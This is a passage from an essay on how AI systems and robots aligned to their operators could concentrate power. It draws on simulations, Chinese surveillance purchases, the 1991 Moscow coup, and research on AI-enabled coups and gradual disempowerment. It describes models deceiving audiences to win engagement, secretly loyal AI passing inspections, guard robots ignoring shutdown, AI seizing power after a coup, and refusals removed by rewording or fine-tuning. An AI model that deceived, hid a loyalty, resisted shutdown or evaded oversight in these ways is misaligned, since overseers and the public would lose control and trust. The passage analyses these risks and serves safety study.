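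| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models misbehaved even when explicitly instructed to stay truthful. The audiences were simulated and the models produced only words, so the percentages are a poor guide to a market in robots, and an increase of 188.6% may start from a low base. But the experiment shows how a product can become harmful without anyone asking for it. A seller who instructs a model to be honest and then keeps whichever version sells best may end up with a dishonest one. As with Hibbard's profit-maximising corporation, the harm becomes operator-driven once the seller notices it and keeps the model anyway.

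Operators make the last selection through the orders they give. A general-purpose robot can do many things its maker never considered, so much depends on who is giving the orders. Developers do train AI systems to refuse some harmful requests, which gives outsiders some protection that buyers did not ask for. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that this protection will hold. Users regularly find wordings that get past the refusals, including on robots that a language model controls, and a tiny amount of extra training can remove the refusals altogether. Owners also have little reason to want them, since few people want an assistant that resists their requests. The interests that count at this stage are those of whoever controls the robot, who may not be the person who bought it. For example, a robot guard that one director bought for good reasons will also take orders from the next director.

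### A target that leaves people out

All four selections tend to narrow the alignment target. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain why a narrow target is dangerous without assuming anything about its members. In slightly simplified notation, b(x) is the benefit of an action x to the members of the target, A, and h(x) is the harm it does to everybody else. A system perfectly aligned to A chooses the action with the highest b(x). Because h(x) plays no part in that choice, the system will prefer an action worth 10 to A over one worth 8, whether the first action's harm to outsiders is 15 or 15 million.

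Outsiders, like the people with a weight of zero in Hibbard's formula, have some protection if the members of A care about them. Outsiders may also be able to retaliate, which lowers b(x) for any action that provokes them. Retaliation has restrained the owners of most earlier technologies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a group could suppress everyone else if it controlled a future system that surpassed humans at practically every mental task. Outsiders would then have only the group's goodwill to protect them.

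Simon Friederich gave a shorter version of the argument in 2023. As Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote it, a completely aligned system "by definition, tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". The operators can therefore use it for anything, including domination. Because this conclusion follows from the definition of "aligned", the argument needs no evidence about any particular robot.

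They reply that the meaning of the word doesn't settle who belongs to A. If A includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is left out and h(x) is always zero. Friederich reaches his conclusion by making the operators the target from the start. The reply is correct, so nobody can show by definition alone that alignment leads to misuse. But the reply shows only that a safe target is possible, and the reservoir company would still have to give up 2 million dollars a year to choose it.

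A robot's goals may also not stay inclusive. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that the techniques for giving a system its goals can also replace them. A robot might leave the factory with equal concern for everyone, but a new owner, a government that pressures the maker, or a thief who copies the software could then change its goals. The people it was originally meant to serve would then have no more protection than anyone else.

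Even an operator who wanted to serve everyone would have to work out what everyone wants. In 1785 the French philosopher Condorcet noticed that majority preferences can form a cycle. If three equally large groups of residents must decide whether homes, farms or factories get water first during a drought, one majority may prefer homes to farms, another farms to factories, and a third factories to homes.

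| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Homes | Farms | Factories |
| Group 2 | Farms | Factories | Homes |
| Group 3 | Factories | Homes | Farms |

Two of the three groups rank homes above farms, two rank farms above factories, and two rank factories above homes. A robot told to follow the majority therefore has no consistent ranking to follow. The economist Kenneth Arrow later showed that this problem is not limited to majority voting. Under fairly mild conditions, the only method that always turns individual rankings into a complete and consistent ranking for society is to let one person dictate it.

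Korinek and Balwit propose giving AI systems only the preferences that nearly everyone shares, such as saving lives, and leaving the rest open. They expect larger groups to share fewer preferences, so the list would be longer for a club than for humanity. This works well for preventing the worst outcomes, such as the city in the drought example going without any water, which no group wants and a robot could safely rule out. It helps less with the many decisions the list doesn't cover, which the operator is best placed to make. Korinek and Balwit add that, without a democratic process to correct mistakes and keep up with change, even a perfect altruist would become a dictator if the altruist had misjudged society's preferences or those preferences changed.

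### Goals that change after the sale

How long an operator can misuse a robot depends on whether the robot's goals change with the operator's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned robot keeps pursuing the goals the operator had when the maker set the robot's goals, even if the operator's goals later change. A dynamically aligned robot pursues the operator's current goals, either because its basic goal is to do what the operator currently wants or because somebody reliably updates it.

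Suppose the reservoir's owner at first wants the guards to keep out vandals and let in anyone with legal authority, but three years later decides to hold the city to ransom. Statically aligned guards, whose goals are fixed, still admit police officers who bring a court order, so the plan fails. Dynamically aligned guards follow the owner's new goals and turn the police away. They also adapt when the city sends tankers for the water, the courts fine the company, or the owner decides to take over the pumping station next door. A long campaign involves many changes of plan, and robots with fixed goals would soon be working against it.

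Static alignment also has drawbacks. It gives no protection if the operator's goals were bad at the start, and robots with fixed goals would carry on with the ransom even after their owner repented. Even a brief overlap between the robot's goals and the operator's may be enough for a single harmful act. People's wants can also change so much that a robot with fixed goals no longer serves anyone and becomes misaligned in the ordinary sense, with the risk of rebellion that brings.

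Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung leave open whether current methods produce static or dynamic alignment. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, since its behaviour changes when the instructions do, while training it on a set of approved answers looks more static. Commercial demand seems likely to favour the dynamic kind. A warehouse that changes its layout every few months needs robots that follow new instructions, but the same flexibility makes those robots useful to anyone who takes them over.

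### What Chinese police bought after protests

Most of the argument so far rests on incentives and simulations. A study of facial recognition in China gives better evidence of what a powerful operator buys. Facial-recognition software could help direct a robot, though it is not one itself. In the study, the operators were local police forces and other security agencies, and the outsiders included protesters.

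*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost three million government contracts. It also identifies 7,837 Chinese firms that make facial-recognition AI. Security agencies had signed 28,023 contracts with AI firms. In a 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

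To see whether unrest led to purchases, the researchers tracked each prefecture, an administrative area below the level of a province, from quarter to quarter. They adjusted for national trends and for local differences in income, population and government revenue. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, or roughly 18 incidents, security agencies signed about 0.7 more AI contracts the next quarter (0.20 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter.

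This could be a coincidence if, for example, fast-changing cities have more protests and also buy more technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather to test whether unrest itself led to purchases. When there is unrest elsewhere in the country, a local thunderstorm can affect whether people protest, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. When the researchers counted only the unrest that local weather predicted, the effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations. Weather without unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks.

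It was harder to find out whether the software reduced later protests, because the places that expected trouble bought the most. The researchers instead looked at weather that normally brings people onto the streets, and found that it had less effect where security agencies already owned more AI. In a place with an average amount of AI, a one standard deviation rise in protest-friendly weather increased unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. In a place with one standard deviation more AI, the increase was about 0.69, or a quarter less. AI together with cameras cut the effect by at least half, and cameras alone made no clear difference. AI in public hospitals, schools and banks didn't have a statistically significant effect either, so the result is probably not just a sign that well-run local governments buy more technology.

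This half of the study is less certain than the first. Nobody controlled the weather, but the agencies chose where to put the AI, and in some versions of the analysis the result only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. The data record incidents but not what happened to the people involved, so protests may have become rarer because police arrested the organisers, or because people saw the cameras and stayed at home. Chinese censorship could also distort the news reports, though counts from Radio Free Asia were similar.

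The purchases also led suppliers to develop more software. In the two years after winning a first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of the extra products were for commercial customers, and most of the products were modest additions rather than breakthroughs. Such firms also became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues found no sign that the winners had been growing faster beforehand, but they cannot rule out that the agencies picked promising firms. They also infer the political motive from the timing of the purchases.

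One operator's purchases can affect what everyone else is able to buy. Chinese police paid for tools to monitor crowds, which gave the firms that made them money and data to develop further products, some of which were sold abroad. A foreign city that has never had a riot may therefore be choosing among systems that Chinese police helped to shape. Beraja and colleagues conclude that China's AI industry and its regime strengthen each other, though they do not claim that the country's political stability depends mainly on AI or that its AI industry depends mainly on repression.

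### When other people can make operators care

However, operators do not make these choices alone. Employees, customers and shareholders put pressure on companies that behave badly, and people who use robots are subject to the same laws as everyone else. Korinek and Balwit point out that a civilian may not program a robot to kill someone, so existing rules already give AI systems some social alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that misuse brings bad publicity and invites stricter regulation. They also expect people to react more strongly to robots than to software, because governments usually regulate physical spaces more closely than virtual ones.

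This is a strong objection. Few water companies would openly impose 15 million dollars of harm on their neighbours to gain an extra 2 million. In the reservoir example, a boycott that cost the company 5 million would make Y the better choice, as would liability for the residents' losses. But the company will weigh the cost of a boycott by its probability. If there is only a 30% chance that anyone will trace the harm to the robots, the expected cost is 1.5 million, and the company can still expect to make half a million more from X than from Y.

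Outside pressure is weakest against harm that is hard to see. People notice a robot blocking a road, but not what it does with the video it records. Korinek and Balwit observe that operators may not know about a harm themselves and may have little incentive to find out. Customers cannot reliably punish deception either, because they don't notice it when it succeeds. In El and Zou's simulations, the models misled the same audience whose approval was supposed to keep them in check.

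There may be no law against new kinds of harm. A law that forbids guards to assault passers-by, for example, might not cover robots that recognise every passer-by and keep a permanent record. A company could follow every existing law and still choose such robots.

Pressure from staff and shareholders also depends on whose interests they share. Korinek and Balwit describe two fiercely competing companies, each with workers, investors and suppliers who have a clear interest in seeing it win. These groups may object strongly when their company mistreats its own people but much less when it harms people they never meet. Pressure from customers can be just as unreliable. Residents who depend on a single reservoir cannot switch to another supplier, and a facial-recognition firm's customers may be police forces that like the product because it deters protest.

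The checks are weakest when the operator controls the people meant to enforce them. A court order against a private company works because the police will carry it out, but in *AI-tocracy* the police were the operators. Protest is one way outsiders get a government's attention, and the AI made protest less frequent. Robots could weaken another check by replacing employees who might have refused an order or told a journalist about it.

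## Robot soldiers and police that obey a few people

A ruler cannot arrest thousands of people alone. Somebody has to drive the vans, guard the prisons and decide whether to shoot if a crowd won't go home. Dictators need this help as much as elected leaders do, but the people who give it can refuse an order openly, delay it, carry it out badly, warn the intended victims or tell a journalist. A ruler who expects this may never give the order, so the need for human help also prevents abuses that never appear in any record.

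Robots that obeyed every order would remove the check that human soldiers and police provide when they refuse one. Five hundred human guards at the imaginary reservoir would probably not have kept water from the city for long, because many would have had families living there.

### Moscow, August 1991

In August 1991 a committee of eight senior Soviet officials tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. Its members included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded almost every armed person in the country. They confined Gorbachev to his holiday house in Crimea and sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of the Russian republic, stayed in the Russian parliament building and called for resistance, and a large crowd gathered to protect it.

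The plotters planned to storm the building in the early hours of August 21, using paratroopers, interior ministry troops and the KGB's Alpha Group, a special-forces unit trained for such assaults. Alpha's officers concluded that they could not take the building without killing a great many people, and told their superiors they would not take part. Commanders of the other units had meanwhile sounded one another out and learned that none of them wanted to attack either. The assault never took place. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles nearby. The defence minister then ordered the troops out of Moscow, and within days most of the plotters were in custody.

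The plotters made other mistakes, such as failing to arrest Yeltsin at the start, so the coup might have failed anyway. But a few hundred capable robots that obeyed the defence minister could have attempted the assault without Alpha's consent.

### Why soldiers change sides

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, the political scientists Chenoweth and Stephan (2008) assembled data on all known major resistance campaigns from 1900 to 2006. They concluded that nonviolent campaigns are more likely than armed ones to make a government's supporters change sides. An armed campaign gives the government an excuse to retaliate. Soldiers under attack also tend to rally behind the regime, according to an E-International Relations review of the book that Chenoweth and Stephan later published under the same title.

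That review reports that defections by the security forces raise a campaign's chance of success by 60%. *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Levine's blog post on Chenoweth and Stephan's book, instead gives 60% as the share of larger nonviolent campaigns that achieve such defections. The book's web page now lists a 2026 erratum, so the direction of the finding is safer to rely on than either number. Defections help a campaign win, but soldiers are also quicker to desert a government that is already losing, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

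Levine adds that friendly contact between protesters and troops helped many protests succeed. Protesters cannot befriend a robot, and they would struggle to befriend someone controlling it from a distant office. Remote-controlled police robots might therefore weaken the check even if each still had a human operator who could refuse orders.

### Twenty commanders and one key

An example with invented numbers shows how much protection refusal can give. A president orders an illegal crackdown that will work only if all 20 regional commanders comply. Each does so with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is

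0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12.

Each commander obeys the president nine times out of ten, but if they decide independently, all 20 obey only about 12% of the time. Suppose that robots then replace the troops in all 20 regions and accept any order signed with a single digital key. The chance of compliance rises to 100% if the president holds the key, or to 90% if a general as obedient as the old commanders holds it.

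But few crackdowns need every commander to comply. If 15 of the 20 are enough and each decides independently, refusals hardly matter, because at least 15 will comply about 99% of the time.

Real commanders also do not decide independently. They follow the same news and talk to one another, and each has strong reasons to do what the rest do. A general may go to prison for refusing alone or for backing a coup that fails. Suppose that 80% of the time the president looks likely to win, and each commander then has a 99% chance of complying. The other 20% of the time the president looks likely to lose, and the chance drops to 54%. Each commander still complies 90% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.54 = 0.90, but the president's prospects are quite different from what they would be if commanders decided independently.

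| Chance that the crackdown succeeds | All 20 must comply | 15 of 20 are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Commanders decide independently | 12% | 99% |
| Commanders respond to the same signs of who will win | 65% | 81% |
| The president holds the only key to a robot force | 100% | 100% |

When commanders tend to make the same choice, unanimous compliance and mass refusal both become more likely. In the right-hand column, the president's risk of failure rises from 1% to 19%. Refusal therefore protects people mainly because it spreads, which is also why an army can seem loyal for decades and then desert its government in a week.

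Soldiers in mature democracies stay loyal to democratic institutions partly because they expect other soldiers to do so. Anything that changed this expectation, including false information, could change what they do, so coup plotters have a reason to look as if they are winning from the start.

### Three ways to do without supporters

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examined how a small group could illegitimately seize state power by relying on AI or robots instead of human supporters. More than 200 ordinary coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but few were in established democracies. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues that sufficiently advanced AI could make coups possible there too, and that the most likely leaders would be heads of state, military officials and the heads of AI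 companies.

The argument is about AI systems that are much stronger than those of 2025 and outperform the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, breaking into computers and planning political strategy. It also assumes that robots can fully replace soldiers. With such systems, three things would make a coup easier.

One risk is singular loyalty, where a robot force or AI workforce is openly built to obey one person or a small group. This can happen without anyone planning a coup, because presidents and chief executives have everyday reasons to want obedient staff. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers in a hurry because a rival is threatening it. The head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey presidential orders. Their developers train them to follow both the law and the president without settling which comes first,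 so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. Google DeepMind's shutdown tests found a similar problem on a small scale.

Even a developer with good intentions might find it hard to write the right rule for which orders a robot should obey. The president has legitimate authority over the army, and a robot that questioned every order would be useless in a war. In a constitutional crisis, courts and officials may disagree about what the law is.

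Plotters could also use AI systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve an institution but covertly serve someone else. A few compromised systems could be the basis for a whole army of robots. The crucial compromise might happen years before the army buys any robots, because an AI system that secretly served a company's chief executive could help build the next generation with the same loyalty. By the time military inspectors saw the robots, the AI systems controlling them might be actively trying to pass the inspection.

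The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far stronger than anyone else's. If many groups had equally good systems, they could keep one another in check. Forethought expects the number of leading AI developers to fall as costs rise, and governments may merge the remaining ones for national security. A developer whose AI systems do its research could also pull far ahead of its competitors. Access could also narrow inside each organisation. Employees and the public would probably not get the most dangerous capabilities, while a chief executive could demand unrestricted use. Automation would leave fewer researchers who could notice this.

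Openly obedient AI workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access to the best systems each make the others easier to achieve. An openly obedient AI workforce could build secret loyalties into its successors on the chief executive's orders. Someone with exclusive access to the best systems could hide a secret loyalty from auditors with weaker ones, or get expert advice on persuading a parliament to accept robot soldiers that put the president first. Secretly loyal systems could also create exclusive access by doing worse work for everyone except their master.

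### Routes to a coup

Forethought describes four routes that use military robots, as well as the older methods with help from AI.

| Route | What happens | Must the army already use robots? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty chain of command | Robot forces openly give too much weight to one person's orders, and that person orders a coup | Yes |
| Secret loyalty | Robot forces pass inspection, then obey somebody outside the chain of command | Yes |
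| Hacking | A group with far better hacking tools disables some robot forces and takes control of others | Yes |
| Secret build-up | Automated laboratories and factories produce a private robot army before anyone can stop it | No |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | AI helps with strategy, propaganda, surveillance and the removal of legal limits | No |

Robots would not have to make up the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters were able to keep the other forces from intervening, and AI could also help with that. In one scenario, which requires no robot soldiers, most officers rely on the same AI system for advice. Plotters hack it and use it to tell all the officers at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. In the example of the 20 commanders, on an occasion when each would have complied with a probability of 54%, this would raise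 the probability to 99%.

The scenarios are illustrations and do not show that any of this is likely. A secret build-up looks especially unlikely because it would need factories that run almost without people, and a large robot industry would be hard to hide. The hacking scenario depends on defenders falling far behind attackers, or on many weapons sharing the same flaws. Forethought accepts that methods for detecting secret loyalties will also improve.

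Once robot soldiers exist, a coup through a faulty chain of command is more plausible than one that depends on hidden technology or extraordinary industrial output, because it requires only a government that buys the robots in a hurry and a leader who wants them to obey. For this reason, Forethought proposes that no one person should command enough robots to stage a coup.

### Robots with a hidden master

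*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses the word "principal" for the person or group that a secretly loyal model serves, such as a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. If a published document says that a police robot must put the mayor's wishes first, voters can complain and other cities can buy a different robot. They can't do either if the loyalty is secret, so the paper argues that AI researchers need to develop ways of detecting it.

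Researchers have already trained secret loyalties into test models, and some audits failed to find them. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, an online summary of work on the problem, these loyalties were narrow, meaning the models favoured their principal only under specific conditions. It is an open question whether current methods could produce a model that looks for ways to help its principal in every situation and chooses its own means. A robot army would probably need a loyalty closer to this broad kind to carry out a coup, since nobody can script every move in advance.

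One deployed model has behaved in a way that looks similar. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to sometimes consult Musk's stated views before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said that this was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. If so, it was not a secret loyalty as *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines the term, because nobody caused the behaviour on purpose. But users had no warning that Musk's opinions might influence the model's answers, and they would have been no better informed if the behaviour had been deliberate.

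A robot that is secretly loyal to someone else can look like a rebel to its lawful owner. Suppose the firm that made the reservoir guards has secretly trained them to obey its own chief executive above anyone else. The water company's directors order the guards to let in a repair crew, but the guards keep the gates shut and ignore the shutdown command. The directors would reasonably call this a rebellion. But the manufacturer's chief executive is also an operator, and the guards are working as that executive intended.

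A wrong diagnosis could make things worse. If the directors decide that the guards have a training fault, they may well send them back to the manufacturer for repair. The chief executive can also call the incident a malfunction and perhaps avoid prosecution. To distinguish a training fault from a secret loyalty, investigators could check whether the guards resist everyone or give way to a particular person. A robot that resists shutdown to finish its task has no reason to make exceptions. Auditors can look for the same difference before a robot is in use by comparing how its AI system treats a suspected principal with how it treats similar people. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* regards this focus on specific principals as an advantage for defenders, but auditors still have to guess whose name to test.

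Forethought points out that people might stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to serve them. The coup could succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves.

### Would robots refuse more often than people?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for many years that robots could obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do. Like Harari, he points out that robots would not act out of fear or revenge. A robot has no life to protect, so it can hold its fire until it is sure. Arkin has proposed an "ethical governor", software that checks each planned use of force against the laws of war and blocks any that would break them. Robots deployed with human troops could also report the crimes they witness.

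Human soldiers can't be relied on to refuse to fire on civilians. In November 1991, three months after Alpha's officers declined to storm the parliament in Moscow, Indonesian troops killed more than two hundred nonviolent protesters in Dili, in East Timor. Chenoweth and Stephan describe the massacre as a major turning point for the East Timorese independence campaign, because a British cameraman filmed it and people around the world saw it. If the troops had been robots that all carried the same working governor, every one of them would have refused to fire on the protesters.

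Twenty robot battalions that run the same software will all respond to an order in the same way. Whether they refuse it or carry it out depends on how well their developers trained them and whether somebody has since changed the software. Arkin's argument therefore shows that robots could be a better check on a ruler than people, provided that the ruler does not control their training.

Refusing to fire on a hospital is also easier than refusing to take part in a coup. A robot's governor can hold a list of hospitals, but the country may be divided over whether an emergency decree is lawful. Forethought notes that developers of today's military AI design it to follow instructions and leave legal compliance to the human operators. To prevent a coup, a robot would sometimes have to refuse an order even when a general insisted it was legal. Armies may not want to buy such a robot, and a leader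 with a very capable AI adviser might be able to word orders so that the robot would obey them.

The little evidence so far on whether military AI protects civilians is not encouraging. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia reduced harm to civilians, and reports that harm increased after the AI was introduced. This does not refute Arkin, since the AI assisted human targeting and harm can increase for many reasons. But Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, gives a reason to doubt that armies will build what Arkin has in mind. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Lewis told Newsweek that armies "rarely ask for civilian harm prevention features in AI tools", and so they do not get them.

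### The robots that armies have now

Ukraine has the most experience with armed ground robots. *These terrifying robots could be the future of war* (Noone, 2026) describes an attack near Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine, in which three aerial drones and two armed ground vehicles killed five Russian soldiers who had slipped behind Ukrainian lines. No Ukrainian troops were nearby. In July 2026 the Ukrainian army also landed a robot with a machine gun on the Kinburn Spit, a Russian-held strip of land in the south, though the raid's outcome is unclear. Ukraine now has several thousand ground robots. Most ground robots in use on either side look like flatbed trolleys on caterpillar tracks and carry supplies or evacuate the wounded.

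People still control the armed robots from a distance, so the attack at Dobropillya required operators who were willing to kill. The robots moved the operators out of danger but didn't replace them. Many of the robots also depend on a private company because they receive their commands through Starlink, a satellite internet service. Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals in February 2026. A company with that much control over communications could stop a robot force from working even if every soldier in it obeyed.

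Armies have a strong reason to end this dependence on human operators. An enemy can disable a remote-controlled robot by jamming its signal, but this doesn't work against an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action. Aerial drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine are becoming more autonomous. Ground robots are further behind, because even the best machine vision struggles with churned-up mud. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, told Noone that he expects the Ukrainians to solve the problem eventually. If they do, the robots they build to resist jamming would also be able to fight without a willing operator.

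Humanoid soldiers are much less advanced. Foundation, a company in San Francisco, recently signed a $24 million contract with the Pentagon to develop them, according to *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026). By September 2026 the company had put only about ten robots into service. They can carry up to 80 pounds and have moved loads in Ukraine, but they do not seem close to handling a gun or advancing under fire by themselves. Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, has spoken of what the United States could do with 100,000 working robots, about ten thousand times as many as the company has put into service. The Ukrainian army considers humanoids too heavy, too expensive and too likely to fall over.

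Police may need fewer officers even without robots that walk or shoot. The Chinese police forces that bought facial-recognition software were hiring fewer officers a year later. But this software only finds people, so officers still have to make the arrests, and they might refuse.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the southern city of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts range from 156 to more than 170. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

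American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can use it to produce and rank lists of targets, choose weapons and plan attacks. Maven had included Anthropic's language model Claude since late 2024.

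Early accounts blamed people rather than AI for the school strike. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign, who said that the site was probably on a list the military had compiled over decades. The school stood inside an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and the school appeared in business listings, but analysts had missed this or failed to record it. Albergotti suggests that AI might have caught the mistake.

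*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises a different account, which Bloomberg published in October, citing people involved in the military's internal review. Bloomberg also reported that the records still described the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but added that Maven then recommended the site for attack and that some staff trusted its recommendations too much. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a human had made the final decision, which Bloomberg's account does not contradict. As of November 26, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

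Both accounts could be largely right. People left a false label in the records, and the software may have passed it to other people who did not check it. There is no evidence that Maven rebelled or that anyone asked it to find a school. In this respect the strike resembles the arrest that followed Facebook's mistranslation of "Good morning".

The strike also shows how refusal can fail even when machines haven't replaced the people who could refuse. An officer can refuse to attack a school only if they know it is a school. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Teams had prepared many of these in advance and worked in parallel, but EconoTimes reports that Maven had cut work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, which left less time for doubts.

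The Pentagon had also removed some of the people whose job was to raise concerns about harm to civilians. A programme that began in 2022 called for planners to map where civilians were and analyse the risks to them before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. According to Bloomberg's sources, specialists in civilian harm did not assess the Minab site before the strike. A government can weaken a human check by cutting the staff who provide it, well before it has robots to replace them.

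A strike based on Maven's recommendations still requires analysts, military lawyers, commanders and missile crews, and Albergotti found no sign that the military or Palantir wanted to remove humans from these decisions altogether. But each person involved now handles more targets than before, so a campaign of a given size needs the cooperation of fewer people.

The companies that supply the software can refuse too. Anthropic would not work on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and Klare reports that the US government barred it from serving the military for this. The Pentagon then recruited other AI companies, including OpenAI, to replace Anthropic.

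## Robot workers and the bargaining power of everyone else

Employers and governments treat water engineers, lorry drivers and tax clerks better because these workers can stop work, just as soldiers can refuse orders. Robots that did most jobs could therefore weaken people who don't control the robots, without physically hurting anyone. Employers would spend less of their income on wages, strikes would do less damage, and governments would raise less of their money from people with jobs.

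Suppose the company that owns the reservoir sells $1 million worth of water a day, and its staff can stop the pumps by walking out. A strike could cost the company $1 million a day. If robots take over nine-tenths of the work, a strike might cost only $100,000 a day, so the company could hold out ten times as long for the same loss. But if the robots depend on a few human electricians, those electricians can still cut off all the water, and may be able to demand more than the old staff could. Strikes lose most of their force only when robots can also do the essential jobs.

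### Twice the wealth, a third less in wages

Losing income and losing political influence are separate harms. In an economy that produces 100, workers might receive 60 in wages and company owners 40. If robots double output to 200 but the workers' share falls from 60% to 20%, workers get 40, a third less than before, and owners get 160, four times as much.

Workers can receive a smaller share of output without losing income. With output at 200, a 30% share would give them 60, the same as before the robots, and a 35% share would give them 70. Owners could also make up the loss by handing over some of their gains, voluntarily or through a tax. The last column shows the result if they hand over 30.

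| | Before robots | After robots | After robots, with a payment of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 60 | 40 | 70 |
| Owners | 40 | 160 | 130 |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 |

The payment leaves workers better off than they were at the start, but 30 of their 70 now comes from people who need little from them in return. If the payment shrank to 10 the next year, a strike would do little to restore it. Workers would still have their votes, and much of the dispute is about how far votes can protect people whose work nobody needs.

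### Whoever owns the robot

The economist Richard Freeman argued in 2015 that whether robots help or harm workers depends largely on who owns them. In *Who owns the robots rules the world*, an article for IZA World of Labor, Freeman asks readers to imagine a robot that can do their job and earn their current pay. Workers who own the robot keep the income and gain free time. If someone else owns it, the owner collects their old wage and they have to look for a new job, probably at lower pay.

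Pacific Standard's *The Future of Work* sets out the argument that as robots become better and cheaper substitutes for people, wages fall in the jobs they can do. For example, if a robot can pack boxes as well as a person for $5 an hour, an employer has no reason to pay a person more than that.

Freeman does not predict that jobs will disappear. Even if robots were better than people at everything, it would still make sense to employ people where the robots' lead was smallest. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, ensures people some work but not a wage they can live on.

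In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon showed that labour-saving machines should raise wages in a well-functioning market if machines are easier to add than workers. Workers then remain scarce, and employers compete for them. Freeman accepts that the long-run record fits this, since wages have trended upward while the return on capital has stayed roughly constant. However, workers would no longer be scarce if factories could build robots that fully replaced them.

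Freeman warns of an economic feudalism in which a few billionaires who own the robots dominate governments as well as markets. The step from ownership to political control is the weakest in the argument, because most of the article's evidence is about incomes. Very rich people do lose political fights in democracies and pay taxes they would rather not pay, so the argument needs to explain why owning robots would change that.

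### Governments that no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. States needed educated workers and willing soldiers, which gave them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even some autocracies invested in education for this reason, and South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations later.

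AI could gradually remove this dependence. Companies that keep paying people lose business to competitors that use cheaper machines. As wages shrink, households have less to spend, so companies pay less attention to what they want. Strikes and boycotts also do less damage. The government collects more of its revenue from AI profits and less from workers, so it loses less by neglecting their education or their rights. Companies that have grown rich from automation can lobby for laws that favour more of it.

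Robot workers could weaken everyone else's bargaining power without any operator wanting that result. The harm would still come from the operators, because each robot does what its operator wants. The owners might lose control too. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee closely, in which case much of the owners' power would pass to the machines.

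Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. People who are relatively disempowered may live comfortably on investments or government payments while their influence over the economy shrinks. People who are absolutely disempowered struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich, perhaps because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that a government that needs people less will also serve them less, even if it must still win elections. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and cannot threaten to strike, but governments in many democracies look after them because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI systems to advise them on which laws to pass and even to interpret existing laws. They add that a government that pays most people's incomes gains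 leverage over them, and that robot police could put down the protests that once backed up the vote. These are plausible ways for democracy to weaken, but they do not show that voters would fail to notice and object in time. The argument also assumes that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share.

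### What oil money did to governments

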